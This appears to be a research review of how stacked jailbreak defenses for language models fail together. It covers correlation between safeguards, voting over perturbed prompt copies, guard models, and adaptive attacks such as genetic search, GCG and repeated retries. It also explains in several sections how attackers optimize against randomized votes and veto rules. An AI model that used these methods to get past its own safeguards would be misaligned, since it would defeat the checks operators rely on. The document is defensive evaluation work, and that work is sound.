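Suppose two safeguards fail on attack prompts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ. Both fail on the same prompt with probability

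p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

This identity is exact for any two yes-or-no outcomes on the same inputs. If each safeguard fails on 30% of prompts, both fail on 9% at ρ = 0, 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1. The usual argument for stacking relies on multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes that ρ is 0.

When the two safeguards' failures are positively correlated, the second still helps if it stops anything that the first lets through. At ρ = 0.5, it cuts the failure rate by 10.5 percentage points, half the reduction it would give if the failures were independent.

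Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of similar and dissimilar safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% expected if their failures were independent, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. A layer of 174 hand-written text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent failures. Misses overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

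A safeguard can have low correlation with the others and still miss many cases. The pattern layer missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and infrastructure. Adding patterns for cloud services cut its overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any three of the judges had missed together. Yang also tested risky shell scripts collected by another team. Every layer missed most of these, and the overlap between patterns and judges was about midway between independence and the maximum. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, so even the favorable result may not hold against an attacker who looks for shared weaknesses.

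### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use such an attacker in their study of a seven-member stack. They tested the stack on Vicuna and, in a second round, on Llama 2, using the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors. One member is a SmoothLLM-style vote over four copies of the prompt, each with 10% of its characters swapped. For each filter with an adjustable threshold, they set the threshold so that the filter blocked 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

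Their main attack is a genetic search that places stock framing sentences in front of the request. It keeps the combinations that make the model most likely to start with an agreeable phrase, then recombines and alters them, for 30 generations. They ran the search separately against each safeguard, with full knowledge of how that safeguard works. They repeated everything three times with different random seeds, so most of the ASRs below come from 300 attempts.

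They distinguish three things that an experimenter could measure:

- **Same request.** The attacker tailors a prompt to each safeguard separately. The result shows whether the same harmful requests can get past both safeguards.
- **Same prompt.** Both safeguards receive identical prompts. The identity above applies to this measurement.
- **Assembled stack.** The attacker optimizes against all the members running together, as an operator would deploy them.

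None of these measurements can replace the others. A prompt fluent enough to pass a filter for improbable text may still look harmful to a guard model, so two safeguards can each be beatable on the same request even though no single prompt beats both. Same-prompt results don't determine how well the assembled stack resists attack, because the attacker can search for new prompts once the safeguards run together, and the safeguards can interfere with one another. Attacking the assembled stack measures the risk the operator faces, but it doesn't show which safeguards provided the protection.

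### No pair with a clear blind spot of its own

The same-request measurement needs a baseline, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna three times without any safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards is informative about the pair only if it exceeds this level.

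Five of the 21 pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026. The three baseline estimates ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so an excess that small is not meaningful. Adjusting for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs without the guard model. The safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, mostly because those are the requests the unprotected model complies with most readily.

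The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are little evidence that the guard is unusually different from the other members, because a member that almost never fails cannot correlate strongly with one that usually does. The guard failed 3% of the time and the vote 65%, so their correlation could not exceed 0.13. The guard was valuable in this test because it rarely failed.

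These correlations are also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the study, the searches shared a random seed, so two safeguards that changed nothing faced the same attack and appeared to fail together. Even after that was corrected, two runs were too few. On Llama 2, the first two runs gave a baseline of 0.504, which no pair exceeded, but adding a third lowered the average to 0.304 and left eight pairs above it.

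### Safeguards that change nothing

For the same-prompt measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled the final prompts from all eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model. They sent all 800 prompts to every member separately and to the bare model. The table shows the results for Vicuna. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 harmless prompts and includes refusals by the model itself.

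| Safeguard | Attack prompts blocked (of 800) | Correlation with bare model | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% | 8% |
| Probe, early layer | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% | 15% |
| Odd-token statistic | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% | 8% |
| Probe, middle layer | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% | 26% |
| System prompt encouraging refusals | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% | 39% |
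| Vote over swapped copies | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% | 20% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% | 26% |
| No safeguard | 0 | – | 73.5% | 8% |

The first four safeguards returned the bare model's response to at least 770 of the 800 prompts, so they are unprotected members against these attacks. The filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of 1.000 because each passes on the bare model's output. Comparing the safeguards only with each other would have misleadingly suggested a shared blind spot.

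The aggregation rule determines how much harm these four do. Like an unperturbed copy, they do not weaken a veto, but under a majority rule they would hold four of the seven votes. All four passed at least 763 of the 800 prompts, so a majority vote would have let through at least 95% of them, whatever the other three members did. Drawing one member at random would give an ASR of 60%, the average of the seven rates, compared with 1.4% for the guard alone. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

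The same approach gives operators a test for unprotected members:

1. Collect attack prompts, including some optimized against each safeguard.
2. Run the bare model on all of them and record which ones succeed.
3. Run each safeguard by itself on the same prompts.
4. Count how many of the bare model's failures the safeguard prevents, and how many new ones it causes.

A safeguard is unprotected against a set of attacks if it prevents almost none of their successes and causes almost no new ones. Counting blocked prompts is not enough to identify such a safeguard. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with the bare model's, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The odd-token statistic blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, and its correlation was 0.520.

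Correlation alone is not enough to judge a safeguard either. The system prompt changed nearly every response and had a correlation of 0.645 with the bare model, but it lowered the ASR by only two points. It mostly changed which attack prompts succeeded, and it made the model refuse 39% of harmless prompts.

A safeguard that stops one attack can fail against another. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with a fixed gibberish suffix but none of the fluent prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when no attack was used, but none of the prompts that the search had tailored to the probe on Vicuna.

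Even the guard model's effectiveness depended on the attack. In the separate searches, it cut the genetic attack's ASR from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model rewrites the request after reading the target's reply. This attack got past the guard 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. They point out that the guard still stopped 81% of these attacks, but 78% also failed against the bare model. The guard may have helped more than that gap suggests if, as in the genetic search, the attacker started from prompts that already worked without it. Still, a test with only the first attack would have greatly overstated the guard's protection.

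### When the vote helps and when it may do harm

The vote was the only other member that clearly reduced the genetic attack's success rate on Vicuna, from 74% to 65% in the separate searches. That comparison understates its effect, because the attacker found stronger prompts when searching against the vote. On identical prompts, the success rate fell from 74% to 60% for those tailored to the vote and from 76% to 54% for those tailored to the bare model.

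The results on Llama 2 went the other way. In the separate searches, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the bare model and 50% of the time against the vote. Most of that gap came from the prompts. Prompts found by searching against the vote had to work across several edited copies, and they also worked better on the bare model, succeeding 42% of the time. But the same prompts succeeded 53% of the time against the vote. The vote failed on 23 prompts that the bare model resisted and stopped only 12 that got past the bare model.

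Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the model's refusals can be more fragile than the attack. If the random edits disrupt whatever makes the model refuse but leave the attack intact, most copies comply and the vote returns one of their answers. In the separate searches, Llama 2 alone refused 70 of 100 prompts, while the version with the vote refused four.

The arithmetic of voting supports part of this explanation. If ties count as safe, a majority vote over four copies can raise a prompt's chance of success by at most about 5% in relative terms, so voting alone could raise the ASR from 42% to only 44%. For the ASR to reach 53%, at least half of the individual edited copies must have jailbroken the model. If the difference is real, the edits must have made the prompts more effective.

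The split of 23 to 12 may be due to chance (p = 0.09), and on prompts tailored to the bare model, the vote and no defense were nearly equal, at 17% and 15%. Pratap and colleagues' results for SmoothLLM on Phi-4 point in the same direction but are also weak. The Llama 2 result does show that the vote gave no measurable protection against prompts that had beaten it in development, although it stopped every attack that used the fixed gibberish suffix.

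### Predicting the stack from its parts

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, stacked safeguards failed more often than predicted from attacks on each safeguard separately. The prediction assumes that a stack fails only on requests where every separate attack succeeded. For the six members without the guard, this gives an ASR of 47%, but the ASR was 57% when the six were attacked together. Each of the four pairs of safeguards they attacked also failed 7 to 9 percentage points more often than predicted.

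They attribute the gap to interactions between members, but some of the pairs make that hard to believe. For example, the filter for improbable text and the odd-token statistic only inspect the prompt, and neither changes the other's input. Yet the ASR against the two together was 72%, compared with a predicted 65%.

Luck in the separate searches is a simpler explanation. A random search sometimes misses a successful prompt that exists. The prediction treats a request as protected if either search fails, even when neither safeguard did anything. Two runs against the bare Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so by the identity both succeed on only 67%. By this method, two safeguards that do nothing would appear to lower the ASR by seven points. If the difficulty of the requests follows a beta distribution, six such safeguards would appear to lower it from 74%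 to 56%.

Whatever the cause, testing the members separately made the stack look better than it was. The six-member stack had an ASR of 57%, lower than the 65% for its best member, the vote, but the confidence intervals overlap (51–62% and 59–70%). None of the four pairs had a lower ASR than its better member alone. With the guard added, the full stack had an ASR of 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference of two successes in 300 attempts.

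On Llama 2, the six-member stack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The refusal-encouraging system prompt alone had a lower ASR, 5.3%. None of the 300 attempts succeeded against the full seven-member stack, but the guard alone had already limited the ASR to 1.3%.

### Refusals that no member makes alone

The safeguards in the Vicuna stack do interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful requests. When the members were tested separately, at least one refused each of 60 prompts. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no member had refused alone. They did no search on these prompts, so luck cannot explain the difference, and all three runs gave the same count.

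Two of the members affect how the model generates its answer. The system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the vote runs it on misspelled copies of the prompt. The model may refuse when both are applied, even if it would answer with either one alone. The probes also read internal activations that the system prompt and the misspellings have changed. Leaving out the guard barely helped, since the other six members still refused 82% of the harmless prompts.

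The full stack therefore refused more than three times as many of these prompts as the guard alone (83% against 26%), while its ASR was less than one percentage point lower. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen because models often refuse them by mistake. Most prompts from ordinary users are further from the borderline, so a deployed stack would refuse far fewer of them. The Llama 2 stack refused every harmless prompt in both sets, but the model alone refused half of the first set and 88% of the second.

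Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, found similar effects when they combined defenses inside one model. They tested 28 defenses and combinations on LLaVA-1.5, which accepts images as well as text, and sorted them by their effect on refusals. A *safety shift* makes the model more likely to refuse any prompt, harmful or not. *Harmfulness discrimination* widens the gap between its refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. Safety reminders and extra safety training mostly produced a safety shift, while rewriting the prompt mostly improved harmfulness discrimination. Random edits to the text or image had little of either effect.

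Two defenses of the first kind stopped much more together than either did alone. On the 7-billion-parameter model, adding example refusals to the system prompt stopped 15% of harmful prompts in one benchmark, and safety training stopped 20%. If the defenses ran in two separate systems and either system could veto a response, they would stop at most 35%, the sum of the two. Combined in one model, they stopped 60%. The joint-failure identity doesn't apply to this combination, because both defenses act on the same response instead of casting separate votes.

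On MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look suspicious, the two defenses refused 5% and 12% of the prompts separately and 23% together, which is also more than the sum of the separate rates.

Long and colleagues recommend pairing a defense of each kind for a better balance, but their results only partly support this. One such pair combines a safety reminder with an instruction to state the intention behind the prompt before answering. On the first benchmark, the pair stopped 36% of harmful prompts, compared with 7% and 12% for its parts, and did not increase refusals of harmless ones. On MOSSBench, it refused 14% of harmless prompts, while its parts refused 1% and 4%. A text-only check on Llama 3.1 showed the same two patterns, but it measured how the model classified prompts, not how it answered them. None of the attacks targeted the combinations, and the study used a list of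 refusal phrases to determine which prompts counted as stopped.

### How far the results carry over

Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as the main target because it is weak. If attacks almost never succeed, there are too few failures to calculate correlations, so the method works best on stacks that fail often, which operators would least want to deploy.

Grading adds further noise. When the automated grader judged the same response twice, it changed its verdict 4.7% of the time, and its agreement with a second grader was only fair to moderate. One of the two authors also labelled 618 of the responses, mostly the hardest cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The author counted 494 as jailbroken, while the graders counted 402. Errors of this size cannot explain the guard's reduction from 74% to 3%, but they could explain differences of a few points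 between the other members. The conclusion about pairs still held under the author's labels, since no pair without the guard was above the baseline.

Newer stacks have done better, especially on harmless prompts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 defenses. Adding more guards of the same type brought diminishing returns. Two guard models that check responses reduced attack success by 67% and 71% on their own and by 84% together. If their failures had been independent, the combined reduction would have been roughly 90%. Adding two more guards raised the reduction only to 88%.

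Luo and Han then tested their strongest combination on two small commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It used two guards on the prompt, a safety reminder and three guards on the response. It reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini, but it also refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The undefended models refused none of them. A simpler pair of prompt guards reduced attack success by 90% and 85% and refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts. So a stack doesn't have to refuse most borderline prompts. However, Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models and did not adapt them to the stacks.

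*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for a combination in commercial use, which pairs a probe that reads Claude's internal activations with a separate classifier that reads the conversation. On thousands of human-written jailbreak attempts, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed overlook this result when they write that nobody had measured whether any pair of safeguards fails on different inputs. Their own probes stopped almost nothing on Vicuna, so Anthropic's result also shows that the type of safeguard is a poor guide to its strength.

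The Anthropic system combines its members' scores instead of giving each member a veto. The probe checks every conversation and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to the classifier. The system then compares a weighted average of the two scores with a single threshold. Two moderately suspicious scores can therefore block a response together, and a mild false alarm from one member won't necessarily block it. In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, though most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons.

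This design uses far less computation than running the classifier on every conversation, but it loses one advantage of a veto. If an attack keeps the probe's score below the threshold for sending a conversation to the classifier, the classifier never runs and so cannot block the attack.

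## Attackers who optimize against the vote

Most of the success rates so far come from prompts that attackers tuned on an undefended model. An adaptive attacker instead tunes prompts on the defended system, searching for ones that get past the aggregation rule.

A prompt only has to work once against a bare model, but to beat a vote it has to keep working when the defense edits it at random. The outcome depends on the per-copy failure rate p, the probability that the attack succeeds on a given edited copy. With ten copies, an attack has an even chance of winning a majority vote at p = 0.55 and a 90% chance at p = 0.73. Under a veto, where the attack must succeed on every copy, the same chances require a p of 0.93 and 0.99. *The Great Pretender* (2026) makes a similar distinction for repeated sampling, between prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts and prompts that succeed every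 time.

Fluent prompts often have a high p without tuning, but an attacker who wants a GCG suffix with a high p has to search for one deliberately.

### SmoothLLM's own adaptive test

GCG relies on gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. A vote has no usable gradient because its result jumps from 0 to 1 when the count passes the threshold. Robey and colleagues state as a formal proposition that GCG therefore cannot attack SmoothLLM adaptively. The proposition applies only to GCG. Attackers can still use a search that only scores candidate prompts, such as a genetic search, because it needs no gradients from the defense.

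The SmoothLLM paper also tested attacks optimized against the defense. Averaging GCG's objective over the edited copies failed because character edits change how a text splits into tokens, so the copies' gradients had different sizes and could not be combined. The paper then used a differentiable surrogate that edits whole tokens rather than characters, optimized suffixes against it, and tested them on SmoothLLM itself with ten copies and the majority rule. The suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes.

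This is weak evidence of robustness, because the search ran on a surrogate rather than the deployed rule. The surrogate replaces tokens and leaves the request untouched, while SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt. A suffix that survives the surrogate's edits could still fail under SmoothLLM's. Robey and colleagues also don't report how often the suffixes beat the surrogate, so readers can't distinguish a failed search from a failed transfer.

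Researchers who attack image classifiers had already run into this problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked defenses that contain steps without a usable gradient. Their method runs the input through the real defense and uses a smooth approximation only to calculate the gradient. When they used the approximation both to run the input and to calculate the gradient, the attack was many times weaker or failed completely. SmoothLLM's test used its surrogate for both steps. A search on the real rule can do much better. Alotaibi and Ahmed used one to beat a four-copy vote on half of their requests to Llama 2.

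### Averaging over the randomness

Random edits make each run of a defense different, so an attacker who searches using only one run gets misleading feedback. Athalye and colleagues showed that the attacker can instead optimize the average over the defense's random choices. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample of random draws.

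For a vote, the average label over all possible edits is p. Raising p increases the attack's chance of winning, D(p), under every threshold, so an attacker can still optimize p, although the randomness makes the search noisier and means it requires more computation.

One of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used a small set of fixed random patterns, which left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. An attack that averaged over the full distribution of patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted it as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Such an attack would usually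 also beat a ten-copy veto.

Text is harder to optimize than images because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. The image results show that attackers can in principle overcome randomness, but adversarial suffixes that do so may still be hard to find.

### What happened to other language-model defenses

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested defenses on the deliberately simple task of stopping a model from writing the word "purple". One defense paraphrased each prompt before a specially trained model answered it. This defense stopped at least 99.6% of attacks with standard suffixes on three models, but only 10% to 38% once the attacker knew about the paraphrasing. The share stopped by a filter for improbable text fell from 100% to between 0% and 24%.

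The paraphrasing result matters for defenses that vote over rewritten copies, because an attack that can steer the rewriting model once may steer it in most copies. Kim and colleagues did not test SmoothLLM or any other vote.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacking 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and they adapted the attack to each defense. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

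None of the 12 defenses voted over randomly edited copies. The closest was MELON, which runs a model twice, the second time with a different user request, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. The search beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. These results are a good reason to distrust any defense tested only against ready-made attacks, but they do not measure how well a vote would resist the search. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

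### The adaptive test of Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Lin and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on voting defenses, including their own two-stage method. They ran PAIR against each defended system, so the attacking model revised its prompts in response to the defense's replies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, first for PAIR prompts tuned on the undefended model and then for the adaptive version.

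| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 52 / 60 | 6 / 8 | 24 / 28 | 34 / 40 |
| SemanticSmooth, trained choice | 22 / 28 | 4 / 4 | 14 / 16 | 24 / 22 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 36 / 40 | 2 / 4 | 20 / 24 | 22 / 30 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, trained choice | 20 / 22 | 2 / 2 | 10 / 12 | 12 / 16 |
| Erase-and-Check | 6 / 12 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 10 |

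Adapting the attack raised most of the rates slightly. Every percentage is even, which suggests 50 requests per cell, so the rise from 20% to 22% on Vicuna is probably one extra success. Erase-and-Check, the only defense in the table that uses a veto, had the lowest adaptive rate on three models and tied for the lowest on Llama 2.

The small increases could mean that the defenses are robust or that the attack was weak. Other results in the same paper suggest that the attack was weak. AutoDAN-Turbo, which Lin and colleagues ran only in its non-adaptive form, succeeded against the trained version of their method 38% of the time on Vicuna, 38% on Qwen2.5 and 31% on GPT-3.5. Adaptive PAIR succeeded 22%, 12% and 16% of the time on the same models, so it cannot have come close to the worst case.

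Because their defense is not differentiable, Lin and colleagues restricted the test to black-box attacks, which use only the system's replies. Athalye and colleagues' results show why non-differentiability is not a good reason to rule out gradient-based attacks. The restriction also doesn't explain why Lin and colleagues adapted only PAIR, since AutoDAN-Turbo works from replies too.

### Trying again

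An attacker can also submit the same prompt repeatedly. If each attempt gets fresh edits and succeeds with probability D, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

1 − (1 − D)^T.

With ten copies and p = 0.3, the majority rule fails 4.7% of the time. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 0.62 probability of succeeding at least once. The table gives calculated rates for this prompt and for a sturdier one with p = 0.6.

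| Rule | p = 0.3, one try | 20 tries | 1,000 tries | p = 0.6, one try | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 10 copies | 4.7% | 62% | about 100% | 63% | about 100% |
| Majority, 50 copies | 0.09% | 1.8% | 61% | 90% | about 100% |
| Veto, 10 copies | 0.0006% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 11% |

Retries help an attacker only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies two possible sources of difference, a random attack and a random target or defense. A randomized defense therefore gives the attacker new chances that a deterministic one would not. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defenses should avoid randomness where possible if the attacker knows how they work.

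Chatbots usually sample their replies, so retrying a harmful request can work even without a defense or a jailbreak. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to undefended models and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. On Vicuna, the success rate was 58% with five attempts, 83% with 15 and 98% with 80. On Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 5% with five attempts to 9% with 80. The benefit of retrying depends on how many requests have a per-attempt success probability p above zero.

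### Four ways to limit retries

An operator can fix the randomness by deriving the edits from the prompt and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same edits. If the model's sampling is also fixed, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an identical prompt. But changing one character of the prompt produces a new set of edits and barely changes p, so this method stops only exact repeats. The key must be secret because an attacker who could predict the edits would need to beat only one known set of copies.

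**Limiting attempts.** To keep the total risk below 5% over 20 attempts, the defense must fail on at most 0.26% of attempts. At p = 0.3, a majority vote needs 40 copies for this. A limit per account does little against someone who has many accounts, or who develops the prompt on a private copy of an open-weight model and submits it only after it works.

Running more copies helps only against prompts with p below the threshold, and an attacker who optimizes p tries to push it above that threshold. In the table, going from 10 copies to 50 raises the sturdier prompt's success rate from 63% to 90%.

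A veto is the hardest rule for an attacker to beat, but it also refuses the most harmless prompts and offers little protection against an attack with p close to 1.

These measures can be combined, but they also affect honest users. Someone whose harmless prompt is refused because of an unlucky set of edits can normally try again, but with fixed randomness they get the same refusal until they reword the prompt.

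### Who pays more

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears most of the computational burden. GCG's default settings run 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries per suffix, while SmoothLLM runs the model once for each of the N copies of a prompt. They describe the difference as five to six orders of magnitude. However, the ratio is 25,600 with ten copies, and it falls from 128,000 to 12,800 as the number of copies rises from two to 20, so the difference is four to five orders of magnitude.

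The two kinds of query also take different amounts of compute. GCG only scores how likely a fixed opening is, whereas SmoothLLM generates whole responses. On the hardware used for Llama 2, GCG took about two hours per suffix and SmoothLLM took about 4.4 seconds per prompt with ten copies, a ratio of roughly 1,650. This is well below the ratio implied by the query counts.

More importantly, the attacker can reuse a suffix after finding it once, while the defender must run extra generations for every prompt, including the harmless ones. Ten copies mean nine extra generations per prompt, so after about 28,000 prompts the defender has made more extra queries than the attacker needed for a suffix. Lin and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per prompt for their ten-copy defense, compared with 0.7 seconds for the baseline. The comparison with GCG also doesn't cover fluent attacks. PAIR's inventors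 report that it needs about 20 queries, as many model runs as a ten-copy defense uses on two prompts.

A vote makes an adaptive search slower. An attacker who scored every GCG candidate on ten edited copies would need 2.56 million queries, or about 20 hours on the same hardware. That may deter casual attackers, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense offers no real computational security if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues likewise hold that making an attack ten times slower does not make a defense more robust.

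### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first specify the rule that the operator will deploy, including the number of copies, the threshold, the treatment of ties, the type and amount of editing, and the judge. The operator has to fix all of these before the attack begins. For their main chart, Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of N and q and plotted the best-performing ones, but an operator cannot know in advance which ones those will be. The attacker should then optimize against the exact system specified, knowing everything except the random draws.

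The ASR should measure the response that the user receives, as scored by a judge that plays no part in the vote. The tilted variant of SmoothLLM shows how far the vote and the response can diverge. Lin and colleagues' paper has a similar ambiguity. When the vote is to accept, their equation returns the model's answer to G, their symbol for the harmful request without the attack. A deployed system receives only the full attack prompt and has no reliable way to extract G from it. If the experiment followed the equation, the model would usually have refused G even after the attack won the vote.

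The number of attempts matters as much as the aggregation rule. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and recommends reporting failure rates for several attempt budgets. Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly reports a jailbreak 2% of the time has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. In the same study, the measured success rate of repeating unchanged requests was 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 50% using a stricter judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

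If an evaluation uses several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input before averaging. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of requests, the system is vulnerable on 60%, even though each attack's ASR is only 30%.

Finally, the evaluation should report the refusal rate on harmless prompts, because any system can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything. It should measure this rate on realistic traffic, with the same settings as the ASR. If the defense limits retries or fixes its randomness, the evaluation should also report how many harmless prompts get no answer within the allowed attempts.
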